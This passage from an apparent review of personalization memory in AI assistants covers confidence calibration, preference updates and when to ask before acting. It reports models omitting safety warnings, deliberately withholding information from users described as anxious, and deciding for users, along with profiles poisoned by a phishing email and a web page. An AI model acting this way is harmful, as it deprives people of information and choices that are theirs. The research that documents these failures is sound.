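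When a new statement resembles an old one, GUM can merge the two and rate the result again. In one example, the user views ice cream recipes while writing (rated 6) and sends some to a colleague during a meeting (also 6). The merged statement, that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", is rated 10. That jump is too big. Two independent pieces of evidence that would each raise a claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.60 should together raise it to 0.84. The merged statement is also broader than either original, which should make it less certain. And if a rating of 10 is read as a probability of 1, no later evidence can lower it under Bayes' rule.

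In the main test, 18 people ran GUM on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements, chosen to cover different levels of confidence. They judged 76% of them accurate. The Brier score was 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that couldn't search its earlier statements. Every statement with the top confidence rating was correct, and most of the calibration error was due to underconfidence. In a second test, five people let the system monitor their screens for five days. They judged 79% of its statements accurate, and the Brier score was 0.28.

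Shaikh and colleagues describe GUM as well calibrated in both tests, but comparing its scores with the base rate weakens that claim. Giving every statement in the email test a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, hardly worse than GUM's 0.17. In the screen test, GUM scored worse than a constant 0.79, which would have scored about 0.17, and even worse than a constant 0.5, which would have scored 0.25. The lower ratings don't work as probabilities, but the perfect record at the highest ratings is still valuable because an assistant would be most likely to act on those entries without asking.

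The researchers prefer too little confidence to too much, since an assistant that wrongly assumes it knows someone will lose their trust. This is sensible, but a developer could keep that caution in the rules for using an entry and still correct the confidence ratings. If users confirm 80% of the statements rated 6, the system can treat a 6 as an 80% chance of being right.

No such correction would have helped the participant who found an interest in their profile that came from a phishing email. The statement had a fairly high rating. The email may well have been explicit and direct, but somebody else wrote it, and a confidence score can't record who wrote the source.

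### Stated confidence in more recent models

GUM used models from 2024 and early 2025. The 2026 studies cover newer models, but most measure something slightly different from whether a stated confidence about a real user is accurate.

In the largest study, *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then asked the models to do tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged 35% to 49% of each model's claims to be unsupported by the facts. Some tasks almost required the models to invent details, and the rate was 58% for describing a home they knew nothing about, compared with 27% for choosing gifts.

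Each model also reviewed its own answers. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 49%. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58% of its claims, while the judge flagged 43%. Models that flagged fewer of their own claims tended to make more unsupported ones, although with 12 models this pattern could be chance. The reviews were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer had more unsupported claims than was typical for that model and another had fewer, the reviews ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A developer can therefore use a model's reviews to decide which of its guesses to check first, but not to choose between models.

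The error rate depended heavily on the prompt. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and link each item to its evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. A memory system could write its entries this way instead of extracting them from a dating profile that the model has embellished.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B extract lasting facts and preferences from mostly real ChatGPT conversations and give each a confidence score. They discarded everything below 0.4. Human annotators checked 1,983 of the remaining entries and still marked 1,225 as uncertain or wrong. In just over half of those cases, the model had inferred a lasting trait from thin evidence, for example by concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French.

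The annotators didn't know the users, so they judged whether the conversation supported an entry, not whether it was true. A small classifier trained on their judgements caught 93% of the problematic entries, though about four in ten of the entries it flagged were fine. In a trial with 250 entries, sending the flagged ones back for revision raised the share people accepted from 58% to over 90%. This suggests that adding an outside check to a model's own confidence score helps considerably.

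*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's confidence with what real users did. A small model, Ministral 3 8B, was given a person's past likes and dislikes of comments on a Luxembourgish news site and had to predict their next reaction. It was right 54% of the time. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence was almost no help in telling right predictions from wrong ones. A simple rule based on the person's past share of likes was right 59% of the time. After training on other users' reactions, the model was right 76% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 20 percentage points to 0.6.

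The model was small and worked mostly in Luxembourgish, and its confidence came from the probabilities it assigned to its words rather than from a number it wrote down. But the improvement shows that a model can learn to be well calibrated about individual people from records of what other people did.

Written confidence numbers tend to reflect the model's habits. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition and depended more on the model than on the catalogue it was recommending from. On a film catalogue, at least 97% of the models' recommendations were in the catalogue, but their average confidence was 78 to 86. The study concerned whether items exist, not what users like, but a model that writes "80" for most films may well do the same for most preferences.

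Models can also adjust their estimates by the wrong amount as evidence builds up. *BayesBench* (2026) tested whether they could infer a user's type from a series of film ratings. Larger models improved as ratings accumulated but still fell short of ideal Bayesian inference. Smaller models generally adjusted too little to new evidence, while larger ones could overreact when the evidence was lopsided.

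### Numbers, coarse labels or lists of evidence

Confidence is easiest to test and to combine with new evidence when it is written as a number, but the number can look far more precise than it is. The traveller's 0.77 could have been 0.59 or 0.92 under equally reasonable assumptions, so the second decimal place means nothing.

Coarse labels such as "likely" and "possible" avoid this false precision, but only if each has a definition that someone can check. "Likely" might mean that users confirm at least eight in ten such entries. Labels also need to vary to be useful. The confidence tags in ChatGPT's 2025 profile were almost always "Confidence=high", so they were of little use for telling stronger inferences from weaker ones.

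An assistant may need only a few confidence levels, because it has only a few ways to respond. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people which replies they preferred when the evidence for a preference was clear and when it was uncertain. With clear evidence, 90% chose a reply that simply acted on the preference. Only 9% did so when the evidence was uncertain, and most preferred a reply that asked, checked or offered alternatives.

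Models in the same study often ignored the difference, acting on uncertain preferences in 59% of replies. Adding a structured history of the user's preferences to the prompt didn't reliably help. When Dey and colleagues told the models which kind of response was right, they produced it 95% of the time. A label such as "possible" should therefore come with an instruction, such as "ask before relying on this". Kwon similarly found that an "unverified" tag alone wasn't enough to stop models from acting on a confidently worded sentence.

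The third option is to list the evidence without a score, as the memory system HabitusMem does. A list takes up more of the prompt, and the answering model has to weigh the evidence again each time, with all the errors described above. But a list keeps information that a score discards, and makes it easier to notice when there is no evidence. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) asked small models about facts that invented users had never mentioned. A model that could search the users' messages, and was told to admit when it found nothing relevant, did so 99% of the time. A model trained on the same messages made that admission 53% of the time with the instruction and 9% without it.

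The system should store the evidence permanently and derive a coarse label from it for everyday use, because it couldn't recalculate its confidence from a stored "0.77" alone. If one of the three quiet restaurants turns out to have been for the colleague who is hard of hearing, the system can remove that booking from the evidence, recalculate the confidence as 0.63, and revise the label to match.

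## Updating preferences that change or conflict

Removing the colleague's booking corrects a mistake about the past. An accurate entry can also become outdated when the traveller's preferences change. How the system should respond depends on the kind of evidence it has.

| What happens | Example | What to do with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| The user states a change | "I've started eating meat again" | Replace it and keep the old version as history |
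| An event implies a change | The traveller mentions a new baby | Lower its confidence and ask when it next matters |
| Behaviour drifts away from it | Four lively restaurants in a row | Lower the confidence of a guess, but ask about a statement |
| The user withdraws it | "Stop picking restaurants by how quiet they are" | Stop using it without recording it as false |
| Two entries hold in different situations | Quiet dinners with clients, lively ones with friends | Keep both and narrow each to its situation |

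Suppose the traveller, who once wrote "I don't eat meat", orders fish. The order may not contradict that statement, since many people don't count fish as meat, and the dish may have been for someone else. The system should store the order as an observation, leave the limit in place and ask the traveller about it. If the traveller answers "I eat fish now", only part of the limit has changed. Replacing "Doesn't eat meat" with "Eats fish" would lose the limit on other meat, such as chicken, so the new entry should be "Eats fish but no other meat".

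### Finding the entry that a statement replaces

Before a system replaces an entry, it has to work out which one the new statement is about. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, studied this step in October by checking the memory text in the prompt before the model wrote anything. In their example, a meeting with Alex moves from 9:30 to 10:45. An assistant that answers "10:45" may have had both times in its prompt and happened to pick the right one.

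In Deng and Sinchaisri's system, each fact that can change has a key, such as the time of the meeting with Alex. When a new fact arrives with the same key, the system stops retrieving the old one but keeps it as history. Across 1,200 test queries, none of the prompts built this way contained an outdated value. When the system ignored the keys, 70.3% of prompts contained one, usually alongside the current value. The test exaggerates the problem, because 80% of its facts changed at least once. After reweighting the results so that 70% of facts never changed, they found that 87.7% of prompts were free of errors with keys and 60.3% without them.

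These results depend on accurate keys. If the system fails to link two statements about the same thing, both stay active. If it wrongly links statements about different things, it retires a fact that is still true, and the prompt doesn't show that the fact is missing. Deng and Sinchaisri compared a simple rule-based program with four language models on reworded messages. The models recognised at least 98% of the keys, compared with 81% for the program, but only 56% to 64% of the models' prompts were free of errors, compared with 78% of the program's. The program missed 245 keys but never assigned a wrong one. Each model missed 5 to 25 keys but filed 13 to 93 messages under the wrong fact about the right person.

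These were small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may assign keys more accurately. But the test also supplied a fixed list of things that could change, and preferences don't come with one. Without such a list, no method gave the old and new statements the same key in more than two of 32 LongMemEval questions about updated facts. If a system files everything about food under "diet", "I eat fish now" could wrongly replace the limit on meat. Leaving both entries active is safer when the match is doubtful, because the conflict remains visible.

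Even with correct keys, 12.1% of prompts contained a fact about someone else with the same first name. Keeping only facts about the recipient of the user's message solved this but lost 98% of the facts about third parties. Estimating which person the user probably meant cut the error rate to 3.2% with almost no loss. The "late" in the paper's title refers to memory that arrives after the model has started processing the request. The search took under a millisecond, but adding the memory text raised the typical wait for the first word from about 0.3 to 1.2 seconds.

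Updates should also depend on how firmly the user speaks. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes a memory system in which "moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but if the user is only "thinking about moving to London", the system keeps both entries. Likewise, the traveller's "I might go vegetarian after the summer" should not change current entries.

### Why a model may still use the old value

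A model that receives both the old and new values of an item can give the old one even when it is clear which came last. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by updating the same item repeatedly and asking for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was nearly perfect when the item never changed but made more errors as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same item.

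Qwen2.5-7B was especially prone to error when a dialogue mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question. In dialogues about meals, music and learning styles, it answered with the old preference in 75.5% to 94.5% of such cases. A reader could take such a mention to mean that the user had changed their mind again, but the error rate was still 25.5% when the mention was clearly marked as history.

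When the model answered with an old preference, its internal state still contained the current one. A simple classifier applied to that state gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8%. Guo and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text influences the next word. If one current preference and three old ones receive similar scores, the old ones together get about three-quarters of the weight. The researchers corrected most of the errors by redirecting attention to the current preference, without retraining the model.

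Newer models handle simple updates well. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no errors. Stronger models struggled when the updates depended on one another. Given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though both got all 40 right when given a snapshot of the final state. A user's preferences are much simpler than these logs, but the comparison supports working out the current state once and giving the model the result.

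Removing outdated facts from the prompt helped a small model more than telling it to use the most recent dated line. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, the instruction raised correct completions from 62.9% to 65.4%, while removal raised them to 84.2%. A superseded entry should therefore be left out of ordinary prompts but kept in the store, where the system can find it if the traveller asks what they used to like.

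### Changes that an event implies

An event can change a preference without the user stating the new one. In an example from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. When a preference has changed, one of the five answer options usually fits the old preference.

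All 25 models chose the outdated option more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of all questions right, and ten did worse than random guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. Two of the newest models did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history, but gained 11 to 22 points when a single added sentence stated the change. These models could act on a stated change but often failed to infer one from the conversations.

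It isn't obvious that they should have inferred it. A language model chose the simulated users' new preferences, and a real chief executive might still enjoy a Socratic argument. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before and after events that might affect them. After 17.5% of the 470 events, two to five of the six preferences shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure leaves out smaller shifts and cases where only one preference moved. The events were things people had planned for the next two weeks, so most were probably less dramatic than a promotion to chief executive. Still, an assistant that rewrote several preferences after every piece of news would often be wrong.

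After news of a baby, the assistant should therefore lower its confidence in the entries the news might affect, without filling in new values. When the traveller next asks for a restaurant, it can check whether somewhere quiet is still the priority. The system has to link the news to the restaurant entry when it stores the news, because a later search for "restaurants" may not find a message about a baby. The program that created HorizonBench uses such links, for example from diet to restaurant choices and from there to plans with friends. In the tests, every model did worse with passages retrieved by ordinary search than with the full history.

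### Behaviour that drifts

For a guess, the odds calculation already handles some drift, since each lively booking counts against a preference for quiet restaurants. But it treats the preference as fixed, so a booking from two years ago counts as much as one from last week. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, give the general rule for a preference that can change:

b<sub>t</sub>(z<sub>t</sub>) ∝ p(o<sub>t</sub> | z<sub>t</sub>) × ∫ p(z<sub>t</sub> | z<sub>t−1</sub>) b<sub>t−1</sub>(z<sub>t−1</sub>) dz<sub>t−1</sub>

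Here z<sub>t</sub> is what the user wants at time t, o<sub>t</sub> is the latest observation, and b<sub>t</sub> is the system's belief about z<sub>t</sub>. The integral allows for the chance that the preference has changed since the previous observation. The system then weights each possible preference by how well it fits the new observation.

Suppose travellers who prefer quiet restaurants each have a 10% chance of losing that preference between one booking and the next, and just enough other people acquire it to keep the overall share at 30%. Four lively bookings then lower the probability that a traveller prefers quiet restaurants from 0.77 to 0.34, compared with 0.52 in the earlier calculation. The 10% is invented, but the earlier calculation assumed 0%, which is harder to defend.

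If a traveller has stated a limit, such as "I don't eat meat", and their later choices drift away from it, the assistant can ask whether the limit still applies, but only the traveller can remove it.

Some systems reduce the weight of entries because of their age alone. Mullick and Tüzün sort facts into eleven categories, each with its own half-life, the time a fact's weight in the search takes to halve. The half-life is 19 days for facts about identity, 6 for preferences and habits, and 4 for practical arrangements. Six days seems far too short for a diet, whose weight would fall to about 3% within a month unless something else, such as frequent use, kept it prominent. A practical arrangement like a 6 a.m. flight, unlike a diet, has a natural end, after which their system can mark it as expired. The same status would suit the Singapore trip that ChatGPT's memory rewrote as having taken place.

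On their own test of 516 questions about current and outdated facts, the system got 76.9% right, against 61% for Mem0. Replacing the categories with uniform rules didn't significantly change correctness, but the share of answers with invented content rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. The extra correct answers seem to have come mainly from tracking what was current, so the results support recording an entry's status more than they support any particular half-life.

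### Scope and status in HabitusMem

HabitusMem, which Lu and colleagues published in November, records both. Each entry has four fields: a claim, its evidence, its scope and its status. For a user who buys dog food, one entry records the brand, with three messages as evidence, and always applies. Another entry records the chicken flavour and applies only to the current stock.

An entry can be active, superseded or retracted. A preference is superseded when a later one replaces it, and retracted when the user asks the assistant to stop using it, though it may still be true. Systems that overwrite or delete the entry in both cases lose this distinction. A few new bookings at quiet restaurants might reasonably revive a superseded preference for them, but shouldn't revive a retracted one.

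A fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, takes part of the raw history and the user's current request and writes a short memory for a separate agent that answers or acts. It keeps no permanent set of entries and writes a new memory whenever the history or the request changes. This means an early mistake can't be copied from one memory to the next, but the model could give the same preference a different scope or status for a different request, even if the history hasn't changed.

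Lu and colleagues trained this writer in two stages. They first taught it the format using 1,598 memories written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then trained it on 18,529 requests, each paired with a memory that began with the preference relevant to that request, marked as active, as replacing an earlier one or as retracted. The resulting writer generated examples for three more tasks: revising entries as new messages arrive, selecting entries to answer a question, and selecting entries to carry out an action, including exact sizes and addresses. Lu and colleagues trained the final version on all four tasks. They enforced the format of the training entries but didn't check their content, so the writer may have learned from some false ones.

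They tested it on two benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 questions about long conversation histories, including cases where a preference has changed or the user has asked the assistant to forget it. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks, such as ordering a delivery or booking travel, based on the histories of 56 users. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly on PersonaMem-v2 and the share of VitaBench 2.0 tasks completed on all four attempts, for agents running on Qwen and DeepSeek models.

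| What the agent received | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen | PersonaMem-v2, DeepSeek | VitaBench 2.0, Qwen | VitaBench 2.0, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Best other memory system | 48.9% | 43.8% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Correct profile of the user | – | – | 11.9% | 15.7% |

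HabitusMem beat the other memory systems on both benchmarks. On PersonaMem-v2, it came within four points of the full history with a memory about one-sixtieth as long. On VitaBench 2.0, it beat the full history by one task with the Qwen agent. Even with a correct profile, agents reliably completed fewer than 16% of the VitaBench tasks, so most failures had causes other than poor memory.

The evidence, scope and status fields seem to contribute little to these scores. Lu and colleagues trained another version to write plain bullet points without them. Its accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 was 1.3 points lower with Qwen and 1.9 points lower with DeepSeek, but it completed more VitaBench tasks on all four attempts (17.3% with Qwen and 13.6% with DeepSeek). Removing the training on revising entries raised PersonaMem-v2 accuracy by 0.7 points with one agent and lowered it by 1.1 with the other. Hiding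 the user's request from the writer lowered accuracy far more, to about 40% and 34%.

PersonaMem-v2 may also be a weak test of updating in this set-up, because the writer received only the beginning of each history, typically less than a quarter of it. The writer might never have received changes that the user stated later.

Smaller tests targeted the fields directly, with ten examples of each situation. When a user had withdrawn a preference, HabitusMem marked it as retracted in all ten memories, while the plain version never did. Yet the Qwen agent answered one of the ten questions correctly and the DeepSeek agent two. Both got nine of ten right when a preference had been superseded, compared with eight for Qwen with plain notes. When a preference applied only when the user was with a partner and the user asked about going alone, Qwen got all ten right with the scope field and seven without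 it, but DeepSeek got only two right with it.

Since agents often ignored the retracted label, the system should usually keep withdrawn preferences out of the prompt. Lu and colleagues describe a case where including one helped. A user had asked the assistant to forget a love of modernist architecture, and three of the four answer options mentioned it in different words. The agent could reject them because the memory named the preference. But the options had reintroduced the subject, which wouldn't normally happen in a chat. The model that writes the memory still needs the record, so that it doesn't infer the preference again.

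### Conflicts with no single answer

Sometimes no rule can settle which entry applies, because the deciding information is missing. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark of 541 such conflicts in the memories of 40 invented people. In 193, a preference depends on a situation that the user's request doesn't mention. In 121, the person's behaviour keeps changing, for instance because they repeatedly take up and abandon a routine. In the other 227, sources disagree, as when an insurance policy requires one thing and somebody has verbally promised an exception.

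Two models scored five other models' answers out of 20 for identifying the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking a useful question and staying faithful to the memory. Even with all the relevant entries in the prompt, the best model averaged below 15. The models were better at identifying a conflict than at asking about it. They did worst when the person's behaviour went back and forth, averaging about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but only around 0.7 for asking a useful question. They typically recounted the changes accurately, then gave advice as if the latest habit would last.

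Yang and colleagues also tested simple rules, such as always trusting the latest entry, the majority or a particular kind of source. These rules can give an answer even when the evidence doesn't support one, although the majority rule tied in 28.0% of cases where preferences depended on the situation. Memory systems often failed to preserve the conflict for any rule to resolve. When they built their own entries from conversations, Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and A-MEM and MemOS in fewer than half. If the memory keeps only the traveller's preference for lively dinners, the model has no reason to ask who is coming.

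The researchers instead had the model choose how to respond before writing the answer. It can commit to one option, give a conditional answer, ask a question, check a source, put off the decision, or suggest something easy to reverse. This improved how well Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o matched their advice to the evidence, but made little overall difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. But every case in the benchmark calls for some caution, so it can't measure whether this approach would make an assistant ask too often when the answer is clear.

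The traveller's restaurant entry could be split into one for quiet places with clients and another for lively places with friends. If a request for a table doesn't mention who is coming, the assistant can ask or offer one of each. But the narrower entries may also be guesses. The system could probably divide three quiet and four lively bookings in several ways, by companions, city or day of the week, and each new entry would rest on even fewer observations than the original. Unless the traveller has said that the choice depends on who is coming, the system should label each entry's scope as inferred too.

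## Deciding when a remembered preference should shape an answer

The traveller asks an assistant to book a table for Friday. The memory contains an entry for quiet restaurants, which the system inferred from three bookings with a confidence of 0.77. The assistant can book somewhere quiet without comment, or it can book somewhere quiet and explain why, for example with "I chose a quiet place because you usually do". It can also ask first, or ignore the entry and choose as it would for anyone else.

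### When asking beats guessing

The best choice depends on how likely the preference is to hold and what a mistake would cost. Suppose that applying the preference is worth 1 point to the traveller if it's right and costs 4 points if it's wrong, since a hushed dining room could spoil an evening with friends. Ignoring it is worth 0. Asking costs 0.3 for the interruption but reveals the truth, so the assistant then applies the preference only when it's right. If p is the probability that the preference holds, the expected values are:

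- apply: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4
- ask: p − 0.3
- ignore: 0

At a probability of 0.77, applying the preference has an expected value of −0.15 and asking the user has an expected value of 0.47, so the assistant should ask. Applying the preference is best only above 0.925, and ignoring it is best only below 0.30.

More generally, if a wrong application costs L and a question costs c, applying beats asking when

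p > 1 − c/L

The value of correctly applying a preference cancels out because the traveller gets it either way. The table keeps the penalty for asking a question at 0.3 and shows how the thresholds change with the stakes. The examples and their penalties are invented.

| What the assistant does | Cost of a mistake | Ignore below | Ask between | Apply above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides which restaurants to list first | 0.2 | 0.17 | Never | 0.17 |
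| Recommends a single restaurant | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Books a table | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Prepays a dinner for ten | 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.985 | 0.985 |

A confidence of 0.77 is therefore enough to rank a list or recommend a restaurant, but not to book one.

As a middle course, the assistant can apply the preference and say so, which lets the traveller object. Suppose the extra sentence subtracts 0.05 from the value of the answer, and a prompt correction cuts the loss on a wrong booking from 4 to 1. Applying the preference and saying so then has an expected value of 2p − 1.05. At p = 0.77 that is 0.49, slightly more than asking, and it remains the best option up to about p = 0.98. If nobody can cancel the booking, telling the traveller afterwards doesn't reduce the loss, and asking is better again.

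People's answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on telling real changes in preference from planted memories, proves a version of the rule for when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The agent should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. With the payoffs for the table booking, a 5% error rate in the traveller's answers would lower the threshold for applying the remembered preference from 0.925 to about 0.91.

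Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that does this kind of calculation. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates possible questions, the answers they might get and the actions that would follow, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often calculated that a question would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning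 models didn't adapt like this, and they generally asked less as they reasoned more.

Models also tend to miss cases that only the user can settle. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, had four models choose whether to save a detail permanently, use it once, check an outside source or ask the user. Asking was right in 12 of the 70 test cases, such as "Make it like last time" when several earlier documents would fit. Given only definitions of the four choices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each asked in 6 of the 12, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B asked in none. The two Claude models did much better when the right choice was to check an outside source, getting 16 and 17 of 18 cases right. Twelve cases are too few for a firm comparison, but missing half of them is a poor result for an assistant that makes bookings.

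The rule covers only entries that the assistant is entitled to act on, so it can't override a restriction such as "I don't eat meat". Also, p has to be the probability that the preference applies to this request, not that the traveller has it. If there is a 0.77 probability that the traveller prefers quiet restaurants, and a 0.8 probability that such a preference would extend to a dinner with friends, then p is about 0.62. For a stated preference, the first probability may be close to 1 while the second is still low.

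### When a wish for short answers removes a warning

A user who owns a portable generator and has an attached garage asks where to put the generator so that it stays out of the rain. With only those facts in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote a 333-word answer that began with a warning never to run it indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide. When the memory also included "Prefers short, simple answers", it wrote a 23-word answer with advice to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house but no mention of carbon monoxide.

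The question comes from *Remembered as Brief* (November 2026), which covers 100 everyday decisions. Each decision comes with saved facts that create a risk, a question that doesn't mention the risk, and two or three critical points that a good answer would include. Five inexpensive models answered every question twice in each of the main conditions, which differed only in what the memory contained. Two other models judged the answers, and a critical point counted as missing only if both judges said it was. The table shows the share of answers that missed at least one critical point.

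| Model | Facts only | User stated a wish for short answers | Model inferred a trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 14% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 9% |

One stated line at least tripled the share in every model. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the answers with a gap gave no sign that anything was missing.

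The inferred traits had a smaller effect, and some of it came from simply having an earlier chat. The models had recorded these traits after a passing remark about anxiety, numbers and forms in an unrelated chat. Gemini missed a critical point in 29% of its answers after that chat, and in 27% after the same chat without the remark. Against this stricter comparison, only DeepSeek's increase is clear, at 8 percentage points.

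The third route into memory was text written by someone other than the user. When the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a line about the user's supposed preferences, two of the five models always saved that line as the user's own preference, and most of their later answers lacked something critical.

Answers lost content mostly because they were shorter. With a preference or trait in memory, answers missed a critical point 14 percentage points more often overall, but only 3 points more often than other answers of the same length. The models cut optional details before critical ones, but still left out too many critical ones. DeepSeek sometimes omitted information deliberately. When the memory described the user as anxious, 78% of its reasoning traces included a decision to withhold information because of the user, compared with 1% when the memory held only the facts.

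The wish for brevity also led models to make choices that belonged to the user. Twenty of the questions depend on personal priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With only the facts in memory, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the stated wish, Gemini picked one without explaining the trade-off in 38% of its answers, DeepSeek in 33%, Haiku in 15%, GLM in 10% and Luna in 3%.

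In a harder test of two remedies, the memory described an anxious user who prefers short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. One remedy was an instruction never to leave out information that could change the user's decision, and to say so if details were missing. In the other, the model first listed one to three points the user had to know, based on the facts and the question but not the user's profile. It then wrote a simple answer that had to include them.

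| Model | Missing a critical point, no remedy | With the instruction | With essential points listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Both remedies reduced unannounced gaps to 8% of answers or fewer, but the instruction left most of the gaps in place. A model can largely satisfy the instruction by adding a sentence saying there is more to know. The model also has to judge what is essential while tailoring the answer to someone who wants little detail. In the two-step version, the profile can affect how the model words the essential points but not which points it chooses. That version also gives the model a concrete list to follow, so it is unclear from the test how much of the gain came from hiding the profile.

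The study doesn't show that anyone would come to harm. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, whichever version of the answer it had read. But Luna can fill gaps from its own knowledge, and a tired homeowner in a storm may not be able to. No domain expert checked the questions or the critical points.

Even so, the result suggests that labeling memory entries by source is not enough. The entry "Prefers short, simple answers" accurately recorded something the user had said, so "stated" would have been the correct label. Yet the entry did more damage than the inferred trait, partly because it reads as an instruction. A "stated" label shows that the user said something, but not that they had generators in mind when they said it. The entry also needs a scope, such as "applies to wording and length, not to warnings".

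### The same preference in two situations

Researchers use the term over-personalization for applying a remembered preference where it doesn't belong or does harm. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gives two examples. In one, a user who refuses to see tribute acts asks for help with their parents' anniversary dinner, and the assistant justifies its choice of restaurant by comparing it to that stated preference, which has no bearing on dinner. In the other, a user says that budget is no concern for a child's birthday party, but the assistant overrides this with a guess and keeps the party cheap because the user once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas.

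An assistant can also use a preference too strongly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) asks models to decide whether a preference should dominate an answer, support it or play no part. If the traveller's preference plays a supporting role, the assistant might list quiet restaurants first and include a few lively ones.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can apply a preference in one situation and set it aside in another. The benchmark, from September, has 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. Within each pair, the preference, the request and the other 15 memory entries stay the same, and only the circumstances differ. In one pair, a user who wants food to be mouth-numbingly hot asks what to order at a noodle place. The user is eating alone in one situation and sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after the table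 sauce in the other.

Eight models first chose from four prewritten replies. Claude Opus 5 chose a suitable reply for both situations in 66.4% of pairs, six other models did so in 54% to 60%, and Grok 4.6 did so in 23.6%. When the models wrote their own answers, they got both right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the pairs that could be scored. They used the preference both times in 71% to 92% of pairs. Choosing well did not guarantee writing well, as Opus 5 got both written answers right only 9.3% of the time.

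In one of Opus 5's failures, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Opus 5 picked the ready-made reply that recommended the ordinary coffee, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. *PairPref* counts this as a failure, though someone who drinks no other coffee might well prefer to wait. The entry doesn't show whether "only" expresses a strong taste or a firm limit, which is one more reason to keep the user's exact words.

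The scores for written answers may be too low for other reasons. The model that judged whether an answer relied on the preference wasn't given the situation, and implicit reliance counted. A milder version of a spicy dish might therefore have counted as using the preference, even though a ready-made reply of that kind counted as setting the preference aside. Lu, Wu and Zhang also left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as one dish for eating alone and another for sharing.

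But the memory had a strong influence. In situations where the models should have set the preference aside, six of them had an average reliance on it of between 65 and 84 on a scale of 0 to 100. Without the memory, their averages were between 8 and 16.

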